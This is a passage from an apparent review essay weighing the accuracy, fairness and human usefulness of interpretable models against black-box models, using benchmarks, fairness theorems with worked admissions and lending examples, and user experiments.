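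This is strong evidence that the courts of Broward County gained no accuracy from a secret score with more than 130 inputs, but weaker evidence about the accuracy gap, because COMPAS is a poor black-box model. The simple models also had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to Broward County's own records, while the company had developed COMPAS years earlier.

Dressel and Farid also fitted a support vector machine, a flexible black-box method, to the same seven inputs, and it reached 65.2% accuracy. The extra flexibility did not improve accuracy, as the argument from noise would predict. This result applies only to those seven inputs, and a black box with richer information about each defendant might do better.

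### Comparisons across many data sets

Any one data set may be unusual, so researchers also compare methods across large collections of them. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every method, which took 68,500 model runs, and concluded that there is no strict tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This means that black boxes are not the only accurate models, but they could still be somewhat more accurate on many data sets.

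*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods, nine for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, on 216 real data sets. The researchers tried up to 50 combinations of settings for each method on each split of the data. The EBM ranked first in both groups. Its lead was clear for quantities but slight for yes-or-no outcomes, where most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The study included no black boxes, so it cannot measure the accuracy gap between them and interpretable models, but its results suggest using the EBM as the interpretable model when measuring that gap.

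Billa and colleagues' benchmark also bears on Rudin's objection that Breiman judged trees by CART. They compared ordinary trees, limited to six layers of questions, with trees from a program that Rudin helped to develop and that searches for the best sparse tree overall. The program's trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate, and they took about a hundred times longer to fit. In this benchmark, the better search made trees easier to read but not more accurate, and additive models were stronger evidence against Breiman's view than trees were.

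The most useful source for a comparison with black boxes is TabArena, a public leaderboard that Erickson and colleagues introduced in *TabArena* (2025). It covers 51 data sets, 38 for predicting categories and 13 for predicting quantities. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, reports that TabArena trains and tests each method on repeated splits of the data, scores predictions of yes-or-no outcomes by AUC, and uses an Elo rating to summarize how often each method beats the others.

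*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. The last column of the table below shows how much lower the best entry's error was on each data set, as a percentage of the method's error, averaged over all 51 data sets.

| Entry | Elo | Average rank | Error above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 6 | 4% |
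| CatBoost (boosted ensemble), several versions averaged | 1,400 | 40 | 17% |
| EBM, several versions averaged | 1,254 | 55 | 21% |
| EBM, one tuned version | 1,220 | 59 | 21% |
| Random forest, several versions averaged | 1,173 | 64 | 23% |
| Linear model, several versions averaged | 988 | 80 | 34% |

The EBM ranks above the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction in 2001. It is rated 146 points below CatBoost, which by the usual Elo formula means it would beat CatBoost on about three data sets in ten. A rating shows how often a method wins but not by how much, so the last column is more informative. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.85 on a data set where the methods compared as they do on average, CatBoost's AUC would be about 0.857 and Kumo-Tabular's about 0.875. CatBoost's lead is small, but Kumo-Tabular's is large enough to matter in many decisions.

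Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on a large number of tables. A lender, for example, can give it a table of past loans with their outcomes and a new application, and it returns a prediction without further training. Such models hardly existed when Rudin published her argument in 2019. At the time, boosted ensembles such as CatBoost were the strongest black boxes for most tabular data.

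*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares both generations of black box with the EBM on four benchmark collections. The figures in the table are the average share of correct predictions, and TabICLv2 is a foundation model.

| Collection | Data sets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
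| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

The EBM scores two percentage points below CatBoost on one collection, about one point below on another, and practically the same on the other two. It scores between 1.4 and 5.1 points below TabICLv2. Rudin's claim that readable models sacrifice little accuracy therefore holds up fairly well against the black boxes of 2019, but less well against those of 2026.

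Eisenberg and colleagues allowed at most 1,600 training rows per data set. Such small tables did not favour simple models, although in theory they might have. A plausible reason is that the foundation model had already learned from artificial tables what real patterns tend to look like. That would help it avoid fitting many chance patterns, but would not make it easier to interpret. Because the tables were so small, these figures may not apply to a national lender with millions of files.

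### From AUC to people

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compared the accuracy of black boxes and simpler models in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a study of the quality of post hoc explanations. They tuned four kinds of black box: a random forest, a boosted ensemble, a neural network and a support vector machine. On the data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model. The additive model, which fits curves where the linear model fits straight lines, therefore closed half of the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. The researchers attribute the remaining 0.017 to interactions between inputs, which a purely additive model cannot represent.

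Because 0.917 is an average over four methods, the best black box on each data set probably did better, which would make the accuracy gap wider than 0.017. But an EBM with a few interactions might have narrowed it. The results also depend on the choice of data. Selbæk and Hammer wanted tables with mostly continuous columns, so they left out a well-known set of credit records in which most columns had only two values. Three of the eight data sets behind the AUC figures concern patients. The others include spam emails, wines and speech sounds, and none concerns lending or the courts.

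A model with an AUC of 0.917 puts 83 of every 1,000 pairs of applicants in the wrong order, while a model with an AUC of 0.900 gets 100 wrong. Lenders, however, set a risk threshold and refuse everyone above it rather than choosing between pairs of applicants.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a loan, that 1,000 of them would default, and that the risk scores of defaulters and of good borrowers follow two bell curves of equal width. The lender sets its threshold to refuse 800 of the 1,000 defaulters. With an AUC of 0.917, it also refuses about 1,190 of the 9,000 people who would have repaid. With the simpler model's AUC of 0.900, it refuses about 1,490 of them, or 300 more. If the lender instead sets the simpler model's threshold to keep these wrongful refusals at 1,190, it approves about 44 more defaulters than it would with the other model.

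So a gap that looks negligible in a table of AUCs can affect hundreds of people. The readable model would match the black box on wrongful refusals if about one in five of the 1,490 people it wrongly refused could use its reasons to get the decision reversed, and nobody could do the same with the black box. No benchmark measures whether people can contest decisions this way.

On some data, interpretable models are almost as accurate as black boxes. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) fitted ten kinds of model to the answers of 442,067 people in a US health survey, to identify those who had had a heart attack. The best black box, a foundation model, reached an AUC of 0.844, compared with 0.843 for the EBM and 0.8405 for logistic regression. For the invented lender, a difference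 of 0.001 at this level would mean about 18 more wrongful refusals among 9,000 good borrowers.

The choice of inputs affected accuracy far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of these surveys had reported AUCs of about 0.89, and all ten models matched that when they used all 39 inputs. Two of the inputs were an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which may well be consequences of a heart attack and so reveal the outcome. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly ten times the difference between the best and worst models. Someone comparing a simple model that left out these two inputs with a published black box that used them would have wrongly concluded that there was a large tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability.

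In the same study, with one threshold for both sexes, the EBM detected 75% of women's heart attacks and 89% of men's. The gap was almost the same for XGBoost, a boosted ensemble, so the EBM's readable form had not prevented it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the EBM's gap to about one percentage point by editing its curves and adjusting each sex's starting score. Setting a separate threshold for each sex worked about as well, and that method also works on black-box models.

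### Foundation models with a readable last step

If foundation models have opened a new gap, one response is to make them interpretable. Eisenberg and colleagues use TabICLv2 to build a separate linear model for each new case. They first fit one linear model, shared by all cases, to TabICLv2's predictions. For each new case, they then find the 400 past cases that TabICLv2 represents most similarly and fit a second linear model to correct the first one's errors on those cases. Each case's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, as in a points score. This method was between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2 on the four collections, and more accurate than the EBM on all of them.

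The sum is exact, but it doesn't show where the weights came from. If a lender used this method on the applicant whose file contains a mistaken missed payment, correcting the record could change which past borrowers the network treats as similar, and therefore every weight in the sum. The applicant could not redo the calculation by hand, as they could with the points score. The researchers warn that an input with a weight of zero may still have affected the prediction through the choice of similar cases. On ten data sets, the linear model for everyone was right 76% of the time by itself and 90% of the time with the corrections, so much of the accuracy comes from the part that changes from one case to the next.

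*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) presents a method that predicts the outcome for a new case as a weighted average of past outcomes, with more weight on past cases that the network represents as similar. A loan officer could then look up the earlier borrowers whose outcomes led to a refusal. On 55 data sets, the method was right 82.87% of the time, against 82.91% for nearly the same network without this constraint.

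With those settings, however, the weight is spread over the equivalent of 29% of the past cases. For a lender with 10,000 past loans, that is about 2,900 borrowers, far too many to look through. The researchers also tried a version that uses only the five most similar cases, which a person could easily inspect, and its accuracy fell to 81.28%. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how interpretable the user wants the model to be. It is almost zero when the weight is spread over too many cases to read, and about 1.6 percentage points when only five are used. Even with five cases, the loan officer can see which borrowers the network selected but not why it treated them as similar.

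Neither method is inherently interpretable by the definition used here, because people can follow only the last step. The methods may still be useful. A loan officer who sees that the five most similar borrowers all ran restaurants, while the applicant is a nurse, has good reason to doubt the prediction.

### Images and text

Neural networks lead on images, but they can lose some accuracy when designed to work through parts that people can recognise. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Rudin's laboratory, describes a prototype network that identifies 200 species of bird. The network compares patches of a new photograph with stored patches from training photographs and adds up the weighted similarities. A user can see, for example, that it chose a species because part of the bird resembled a stored picture of a wing. The accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage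 points below that of the same networks without prototypes, and combining several prototype networks made up much of the difference.

Users read each of the network's similarity scores as a likeness between two visible features, but it may not be one. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, altered photographs in ways that people could hardly see and got such a network to match a stored picture of a bird's head to another bird's belly. Ordinary image compression also changed the scores. The explanation is still faithful in one sense, because the network does add up those scores.

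A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) reported that a standard network misclassified 17.5% of birds, compared with 19.9% for a bottleneck model that learned both steps together and 24.0% for one that learned them separately. On X-rays of arthritic knees, the bottleneck models did as well as the standard one.

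Learning the two steps together gives a more accurate model, but it may also make the concepts less trustworthy. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that a score labelled as one concept can carry other information that helps to predict the outcome. For example, the number for "wing colour" might also encode something about the bird's shape or the background. Some of the better model's accuracy could come from this extra information. If so, the 24.0% error may be closer to the error of a model whose concepts encode only what their labels say.

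In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero. Each unit in such a model has only a few connections, so researchers can trace the ones that carry out a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark. The parts needed for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable ordinary models, and at a given size, removing more connections made them less capable. This is a clear case of the tradeoff. The models are also far too small for the work that people now give to language models.

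The problem of labelling features also arises when researchers apply similar methods to tabular data. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained a neural network whose predictions are weighted sums of learned features, only some of which are active for any one case. The network did slightly better than XGBoost on one of seven data sets and slightly or moderately worse on the other six. To give each feature a meaning, Elhadri and colleagues used a second program to look for a short rule describing the people whose data activate that feature most strongly.

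These labels are post hoc explanations, and many are incomplete. In income data, one feature's label describes women aged 18 or under who work no more than 24 hours a week, but this fits only 236 of the 978 people who strongly activate the feature. A lender using such a network could give an applicant a true list of weights, but some of the feature descriptions in it would fit only a minority of the people who strongly activate the feature.

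### What a benchmark leaves open

Every comparison depends on how much effort went into each method. Billa and colleagues disagree with an earlier study in which another kind of additive model often beat the EBM, and they think the results differ because that study ran the EBM without interactions. On TabArena, a neural network called RealMLP has a rating of 1,220 with its default settings, the same as one tuned EBM. Tuning it and averaging several versions raises its rating to 1,476. An institution without the staff to do that work would gain little by choosing the neural network. This defence of simple models is weaker against foundation models, because those at the top of the leaderboard run on their default settings.

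Most benchmarks also test models on cases from the population that supplied the training data. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) notes that this is true of every task in TabArena. Lenders, however, have to predict how next year's applicants will behave, perhaps in a recession. BeyondArena is more realistic because, for some data sets, the test cases come from a later period or from groups that were absent in training. The EBM matched CatBoost there but did worse than TabICLv2. Billa and colleagues deliberately changed the mix of outcomes in their test sets, and the EBM remained among the leaders at predicting quantities, while ordinary trees fell behind. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their models unchanged to the next year's survey, and AUC changed by no more than 0.002. These results don't suggest that readable models cope worse with change,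 although the test by Bin Tareaf and colleagues was an easy one because it covered only a single year of a stable survey.

A benchmark also gives every method the same columns, which leaves out much of what an expert contributes. Suppose the risk of default jumps once debt payments pass 40% of income, but the table lists payments and income separately. An additive model without interactions cannot represent the jump, because the level of payments at which it happens depends on income. A boosted ensemble can approximate it with many small trees. If an analyst adds a column for the ratio, the additive model needs only one curve, and much of the gap in accuracy may disappear. Rudin's claim was about data that an analyst has prepared properly, so a benchmark with fixed columns may not test it fairly. Such a benchmark may also underestimate black boxes, which can use sources that these tables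 leave out, such as the text of an application.

Finally, a benchmark measures accuracy against the recorded outcome, which may differ from the outcome that matters. The simple models that matched COMPAS predicted arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Welfare agencies that score claimants face a similar problem with their records. In an unusual version of the problem, the heart study's target was whether people reported that a doctor had ever told them they had had a heart attack, so its models learned to recognise survivors who knew their diagnosis, while a screening programme needs to find people who have not had a heart attack yet.

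## Mathematical results on simplicity and fairness

Two equally accurate models can give very different shares of loans or college places to different groups. Rudin argues that readable models help because people can see where a model treats a group badly and correct it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argued in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplicity can itself make a rule less fair. They proved that for any rule that is simple in a certain sense, there is a more complex rule that selects better applicants and admits more members of a disadvantaged group.

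### The model and its two results

In their model, an institution admits a fixed share of its applicants. Each applicant has a set of yes-or-no features and belongs either to an advantaged group, A, or to a disadvantaged group, D. The true score f measures whatever the institution cares about, such as how well a student would do. It depends only on the features, so two applicants with the same features have the same true score, whichever group they belong to. Group D is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have the features that lead to a high score.

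To make this exact, write μ(x, A) for the share of all applicants who belong to A and have features x, and μ(x, D) for the corresponding share in D. The disadvantage condition requires that whenever f(x) > f(x′),

μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D).

The ratio of A applicants to D applicants thus rises with every step up in true score.

A rule divides applicants into cells, gives everyone in a cell a rating equal to the cell's average true score, and admits people from the highest-rated cell down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a rule simple if every cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the others open, and at least one cell mixes applicants with different true scores. Rules that ignore a feature have cells of this kind, and so do decision trees, because each leaf fixes the answers to the questions on the path to it.

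They judge rules by efficiency, which is the average true score of the people admitted, and equity, which is the share of those people who belong to D. One rule strictly improves on another if it is at least as good on both measures at every admission rate, and better on both at some rate. An institution would then prefer the improved rule, whatever weight it gave each measure.

The first result is that for every simple rule, some other rule strictly improves on it. The second is that if a rule ignores group membership and puts applicants with different true scores in the same cell, splitting its cells by group raises efficiency at some admission rates and lowers equity at some, and never lowers efficiency or raises equity at any rate. An institution that ranked people by true score would gain nothing from knowing their group, but one that uses a simple rule has an incentive to use group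 membership against D.

### A college that stops reading essays

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate both results with a college that stops reading admissions essays. To put numbers on this, suppose that 500 people apply from each of two groups, A and D, and that the college admits 300 in total. Strong essays come from 300 of the A applicants (60%) and 150 of the D applicants (30%). An applicant's true score is 1 for a strong essay and 0 otherwise. The college picks at random among applicants in the same cell.

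| Rule | Strong applicants admitted | D applicants admitted | Efficiency | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays | 135 | 150 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| D applicants with strong essays first, then everyone else | 203 | 212 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Group alone | 180 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| True score | 300 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The second rule strictly improves on the first. It gives 150 places to the D applicants with strong essays and fills the other 150 from the remaining 850 applicants. These include 300 strong A applicants, of whom an average of 53 get in, and 350 weak D applicants, of whom an average of 62 get in.

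The third rule shows the incentive. Without essays, the average A applicant is worth 0.6 and the average D applicant 0.3, so a college that cares only about efficiency will admit nobody from D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to real-world laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. A large field experiment found that racial disparities in employer callbacks increased after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race.

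Group membership can even predict whether someone is qualified better than a feature that helps determine it. In another of their examples, people qualify if they have at least two of three skills. Each A applicant has each skill with 90% probability, and each D applicant with 10% probability. If an institution admits half of its applicants and can check only one thing about each, 91% of the people it admits are qualified when it checks a skill, and 97% when it checks the group.

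Ranking by the true score is perfectly efficient but less equitable than ignoring essays. So the theorem shows that a better rule than the simple one exists, but not that the most accurate rule is more equitable. Breaking ties in favour of D only partly solves this. With 300 places, it raises the true score's equity to 0.50, the same as ignoring essays. With 450 places, the college admits everyone with a strong essay, and equity is 0.33 again.

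This matters when an institution replaces a readable model with a more accurate black box and, as is common, leaves group membership out of both. In the example, D applicants make up a third of the strong applicants and 64% of the weak ones. Any rule that does not use group membership and admits more strong applicants will therefore admit fewer people from D.

### What the better rule needs

The rule that does better than ignoring essays uses them only for D applicants. It rejects 247 of the 300 strong A applicants while admitting 97 weak applicants from the two groups. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend letting a rule use group membership. They argue that institutions may already consider the trait that defines the group, such as coming from a poor region, and that where the law forbids its use, lawmakers should know the ban's drawbacks. But *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study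 of how companies check their lending models for discrimination, notes that US lenders may not base decisions on protected characteristics such as race, so a lender could not use a rule like this one if D were a racial group.

The gain for D also depends less on disadvantage than the theorem suggests. When a simple rule ignores group, the proof picks out some of the strongest D applicants from a cell that mixes strong and weak applicants, and ranks them higher. The same step would work for A. If the college put A applicants with strong essays first, they would fill all 300 places, giving an efficiency of 1.00 and an equity of 0. Picking out the best members of any group raises efficiency and that group's share, so D gains here because the rule does this only for D.

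The disadvantage condition matters for the second result, and for the first when a simple rule already separates the groups. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a lower average in D is not enough. In their counterexample, the average true score is 0.182 in A and 0.174 in D, but D applicants have higher true scores on average both among people with a certain feature and among people without it. A simple rule that uses that feature and the group already ranks D applicants ahead, and no other rule strictly improves on it.

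Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a case in which every rule that strictly improves on a simple one must choose at random between some applicants who have the same features and belong to the same group. Few institutions would want to defend such a choice to a rejected applicant.

A more practical difficulty is that the theorem assumes the institution knows the true score of every kind of applicant. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million kinds, so a lender with 100,000 past loans has no record of most of them and only one or two cases of many others. If the lender picks the D applicants whose kinds have the best records, some of those kinds will merely have had good luck. The theorem leaves out this estimation error, which a finer rule often increases. Kleinberg and Mullainathan recognise that learning methods simplify for this reason.

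Black-box models can also simplify by leaving out information. A neural network that isn't given the essays treats applicants with strong and weak essays alike, as a points score without them would. The theorem applies to the network if it also doesn't use group membership and ranks its cells by their true averages. A more complex rule can still be readable, such as "admit D applicants with strong essays first, then draw lots." In the essay example, the theorem is an argument against withholding information, and a college could respond by adding the essay to a readable rule.

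Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open what happens when an institution simplifies by using an additive score, which is a sum of weighted features, because such a score can give almost every applicant a different total and so may group nobody together. The more general version of their theorem does cover some points scores, since it allows any grouping of applicants that ignores A and D. If people with different true scores share a total, and higher totals always go with higher average true scores, then moving up the best D applicants with that total will improve the rule. An additive model with finely drawn curves may have no such ties, in which case the theorem does not apply.

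### A different measure of fairness

In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Agarwal objects that a perfectly accurate rule can count as unfair under equity. In the essay example with 450 places, ranking by true score makes no mistakes but has lower equity than a lottery. Agarwal instead counts four kinds of error: rejecting good D applicants, accepting bad A applicants, rejecting good A applicants and accepting bad D applicants. The first two hurt D and carry at least as much weight as the others.

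With this measure, Agarwal proved a version of the first result that does not need the disadvantage condition. The improving rule still singles out members of D, and the proof does not cover linear classifiers.

The new measure reverses one of the comparisons in the table. With 300 places, the college that ignores essays rejects 105 strong D applicants and 210 strong A applicants, and admits 105 weak D applicants and 60 weak A applicants. If it ranks by true score instead, it rejects 50 strong D applicants and 100 strong A applicants, and admits no weak applicants. The true score is fairer than the simple rule by Agarwal's measure, whatever the weights, but less fair by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's. Which model is fairer depends on whether fairness means giving D a larger share of places or making fewer mistakes about its members.

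### Evidence from data

In their survey *SoK*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) describe the theoretical conflict between simplicity and fairness, but report that the relationship is less clear in practice. In one study they cite, researchers varied the number of features in a model and measured the effect on fairness. The results depended on how the protected characteristic was correlated with the other features and with the outcome, and might not hold for other definitions of interpretability. Ferry and colleagues also point out that improving fairness can reduce interpretability, because some methods transform a model's inputs until they lose their original meaning and nobody can read the result.

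Jo, Aghaei and Benson (2022), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, measured how much accuracy is lost when a model must be both simple and fair. They searched for the most accurate small tree that kept the disparity between groups below a set limit. The best complex models that met the same limit were about 4.2 percentage points more accurate on new cases. That is a substantial loss, but additive models, which are also readable, usually predict better than trees.

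Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, studied the additive points scores that the theorem mostly leaves out, along with decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin. For each class, they looked for the extremes of fairness within the Rashomon set, the models whose error is close to the lowest in the class. One data set covered about 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The table shows, in percentage points, the difference between the rates at which models predicted default for women and for men. A plus sign means they predicted default more often for women.

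| Form | Within 1% of the best | Within 10% of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Points score, up to 15 weights | +16.0 to −5.9 | +21.5 to −12.0 |
| Points score, up to 9 weights | no such score | +12.4 to +0.9 |
| Diagram, up to 7 questions | +27.9 to −19.3 | +31.0 to −22.9 |
| Diagram, up to 4 questions | +27.2 to −18.1 | +29.2 to −20.2 |

The percentages are shares of the gap between the best model's error and the error from predicting the more common outcome for everyone. If the best model made 80 errors on 500 cases and the uniform prediction made 110, a model within 1% could make at most 80.3 errors, so it would have to tie the best model exactly. Even among models that close, a lender could choose one that predicted default much more often for women or one that predicted it less often.

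Shorter scores leave less choice. With at most nine weights, even the score most favourable to women predicted default 0.9 percentage points more often for women than for men, unless the lender accepted a larger loss of accuracy. Langlade and colleagues conclude that such a short and accurate score inevitably disadvantages women on these data. But the 0.9 is an average over five random samples of 500 customers, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so the conclusion probably does not hold for every sample. The pattern was clearer on the COMPAS data, where five-weight scores within 20% of the best predicted reoffending at least 18.7 points more often for African-American defendants than for others.

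Cutting the diagrams from seven questions to four hardly changed their range. But each question can test a weighted sum of many features, so a diagram with four questions may be harder to read than a score with nine weights. Limiting a model's size can therefore restrict fairness, but the extent depends on the model's functional form and on how size is measured.

### Choosing the fairest of many good models

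US discrimination law gives companies a reason to do what Rudin suggests and pick a fairer model from many equally accurate ones. A company sued because its model produces unequal results can argue that its business needs the model. The plaintiff can then propose a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the business as well with less disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a company can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than its current one, although finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

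The essay example shows why there is usually room for improvement. A college that admitted exactly the applicants with strong essays would admit 60% of A and 30% of D. To make the two rates equal, it would have to change at least 150 of its 1,000 decisions, an error rate of 15%. So if a model has an error rate of 25%, another model could in principle equalize the admission rates without making more errors. But the college may not be able to find such a model using the features it records.

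Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) proved in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that searching for such an algorithm is computationally intractable in general, but they argue that this is unlikely to prevent useful searches in practice. When they randomly generated alternative models of the same kind, some had less disparity on new data, in some cases without any loss to the business. For rule sets, which people can read, *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) concludes that a representative sample may be enough to find one that is both accurate and fair.

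In the same study, Laufer and colleagues explain why a court cannot simply measure which model is better. Suppose a lender built its model on one set of applicants and then used it on another, and no two applicants are identical. Someone could propose a rule that accepts exactly the good borrowers in the first set and everybody in the second. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the first set and have no disparity on the second, but be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to judge how a proposed model would perform in future, partly by how complex it is compared with the original, since a simpler model is less likely to look good only by chance. Simplicity therefore matters to fairness for a reason that has little to do with whether people can read the formula.

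Lenders face a further problem because they see repayment only for the applicants they accept. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and it must improve on one of these. This is stricter than requiring equal overall accuracy, which a model could achieve by making more errors about one group and fewer about the other.

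In practice, companies search for fairer models in very different ways. Some people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the best. Others searched less thoroughly, and several complained that regulators had not told them how to test for disparity.

A model that is fair between groups can still treat individuals arbitrarily. Langlade and colleagues cite a proof that if the best model is wrong in 25% of cases, another model with the same error rate can disagree with it in up to 50% of cases. Whether a borrower is refused may therefore depend on which of two equally accurate models the lender uses. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* adds that changes in the training data or the fitting procedure can have the same effect. A lender that chooses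 the fairest model at least has a reason for its choice, but that reason concerns the group and may not persuade the refused borrower.

### Readable decisions for some people

A hybrid model decides some cases by readable rules and passes the others to a black box. This can preserve more accuracy than a fully readable model, but only some people receive a decision they can check. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly such models distribute readable decisions.

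One hybrid that they describe predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data. It has three rules:

- With no prior crimes and an age of 30 or over, predict no reoffending.
- With more than five prior crimes and an age of 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
- With one to three prior crimes and an age of 30 or over, predict no reoffending.

A random forest decides every other case. A 22-year-old therefore never gets a readable decision, whatever their record.

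Jabbar Zare and colleagues define the coverage gap as the difference in the share of readable decisions between the best-covered and worst-covered groups. They fitted about 10,000 models with each of four methods, on COMPAS and two sets of US census data, and kept those with accuracy close to the best. Large gaps by age, sex or race appeared in nearly every setting, and some were close to 100 percentage points. On the COMPAS data, one method generally gave African-American defendants fewer readable decisions than it gave other defendants.

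The gaps were usually widest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of all cases, partly because coverage limits how large the gap can be. If two groups are the same size and the rules cover 10% of people, the gap cannot exceed 20 points, but at 50% coverage it can reach 100. An institution that adopts a hybrid as a compromise between readability and accuracy is therefore likely to choose a level of coverage at which the groups can differ most.

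The gap measures access to readable decisions, not whether the decisions are good. A defendant whom the second rule labels a likely reoffender can see why, but may have preferred the random forest's prediction. If readability helps people find and correct mistakes, a group with less access to readable decisions will probably be left with more uncorrected mistakes. A fully readable model avoids this particular inequality.

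Hybrids can avoid most of it too. When Jabbar Zare and colleagues limited the gap to five points during training, the gap also fell sharply on new cases. Accuracy hardly changed, and the rule lists became only slightly longer. In many settings the models' predictions also became more equal between groups, although the training did not require this. The limit did not make the models treat individuals less arbitrarily. When the rules and the black box both decided many cases, whether a particular person got a readable decision often still depended on which of several equally accurate models the researchers had fitted.

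## Experiments and surveys with people

A readable formula improves a decision only if someone reads it and then acts differently. A loan officer might work out what a points score will recommend, follow it when it is right, and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested these skills separately, mostly in online studies.

In some experiments, one group sees a model's formula and another does not, or one group gets a decision tree and another a random forest. In others, everyone gets the same black box and only the added explanations differ. The second kind can show how people use explanations, but it is weak evidence about whether a simple model would serve them better.

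### Pricing flats with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats. In the first experiment, all 1,250 participants saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. One group also saw a linear model with two inputs, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another saw a linear model with all eight inputs. Two more groups saw these models' predictions without the formulas, and a fifth group had no model.

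The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test flats, and the hidden models were the same as the visible ones. Making a model readable therefore did not reduce its accuracy, which is the situation Rudin describes. After ten practice flats, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve more, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

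People who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. They followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model did, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates. The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 between these two groups. On ordinary flats, people with any of the models made better estimates than people without one, but worse estimates on average than the model alone.

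The last flat, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Neither model included the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who could not. They also made larger errors on a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, had similar results.

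In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the flats by themselves before they learned that there was a model. The researchers then measured how much weight each person gave to the model's advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates a flat's price at $900,000, sees the model predict $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has given the model a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ clearly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. They may have already noticed what was odd about each flat, because they had first looked at it without the distraction of a formula.

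The fourth experiment tested that idea on 800 people. Half of them saw a red message saying that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated predictions than people who did not, as before. With it, there was no clear difference between the two groups. The message improved estimates overall, and a lender could attach a similar warning to a black box.

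In the first two experiments, people without the formula priced the flat better, perhaps partly because they understood the model less well. They seem to have assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low when predicting its output, and their later price estimates may have stayed near that low guess.

People who saw the eight-input formula were the worst at predicting the model's output, deviated most from it on ordinary flats and made the largest pricing errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after they had the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons. It still suggests that a formula too long to use can be worse for its users than no formula.

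### Readable models against explained black boxes

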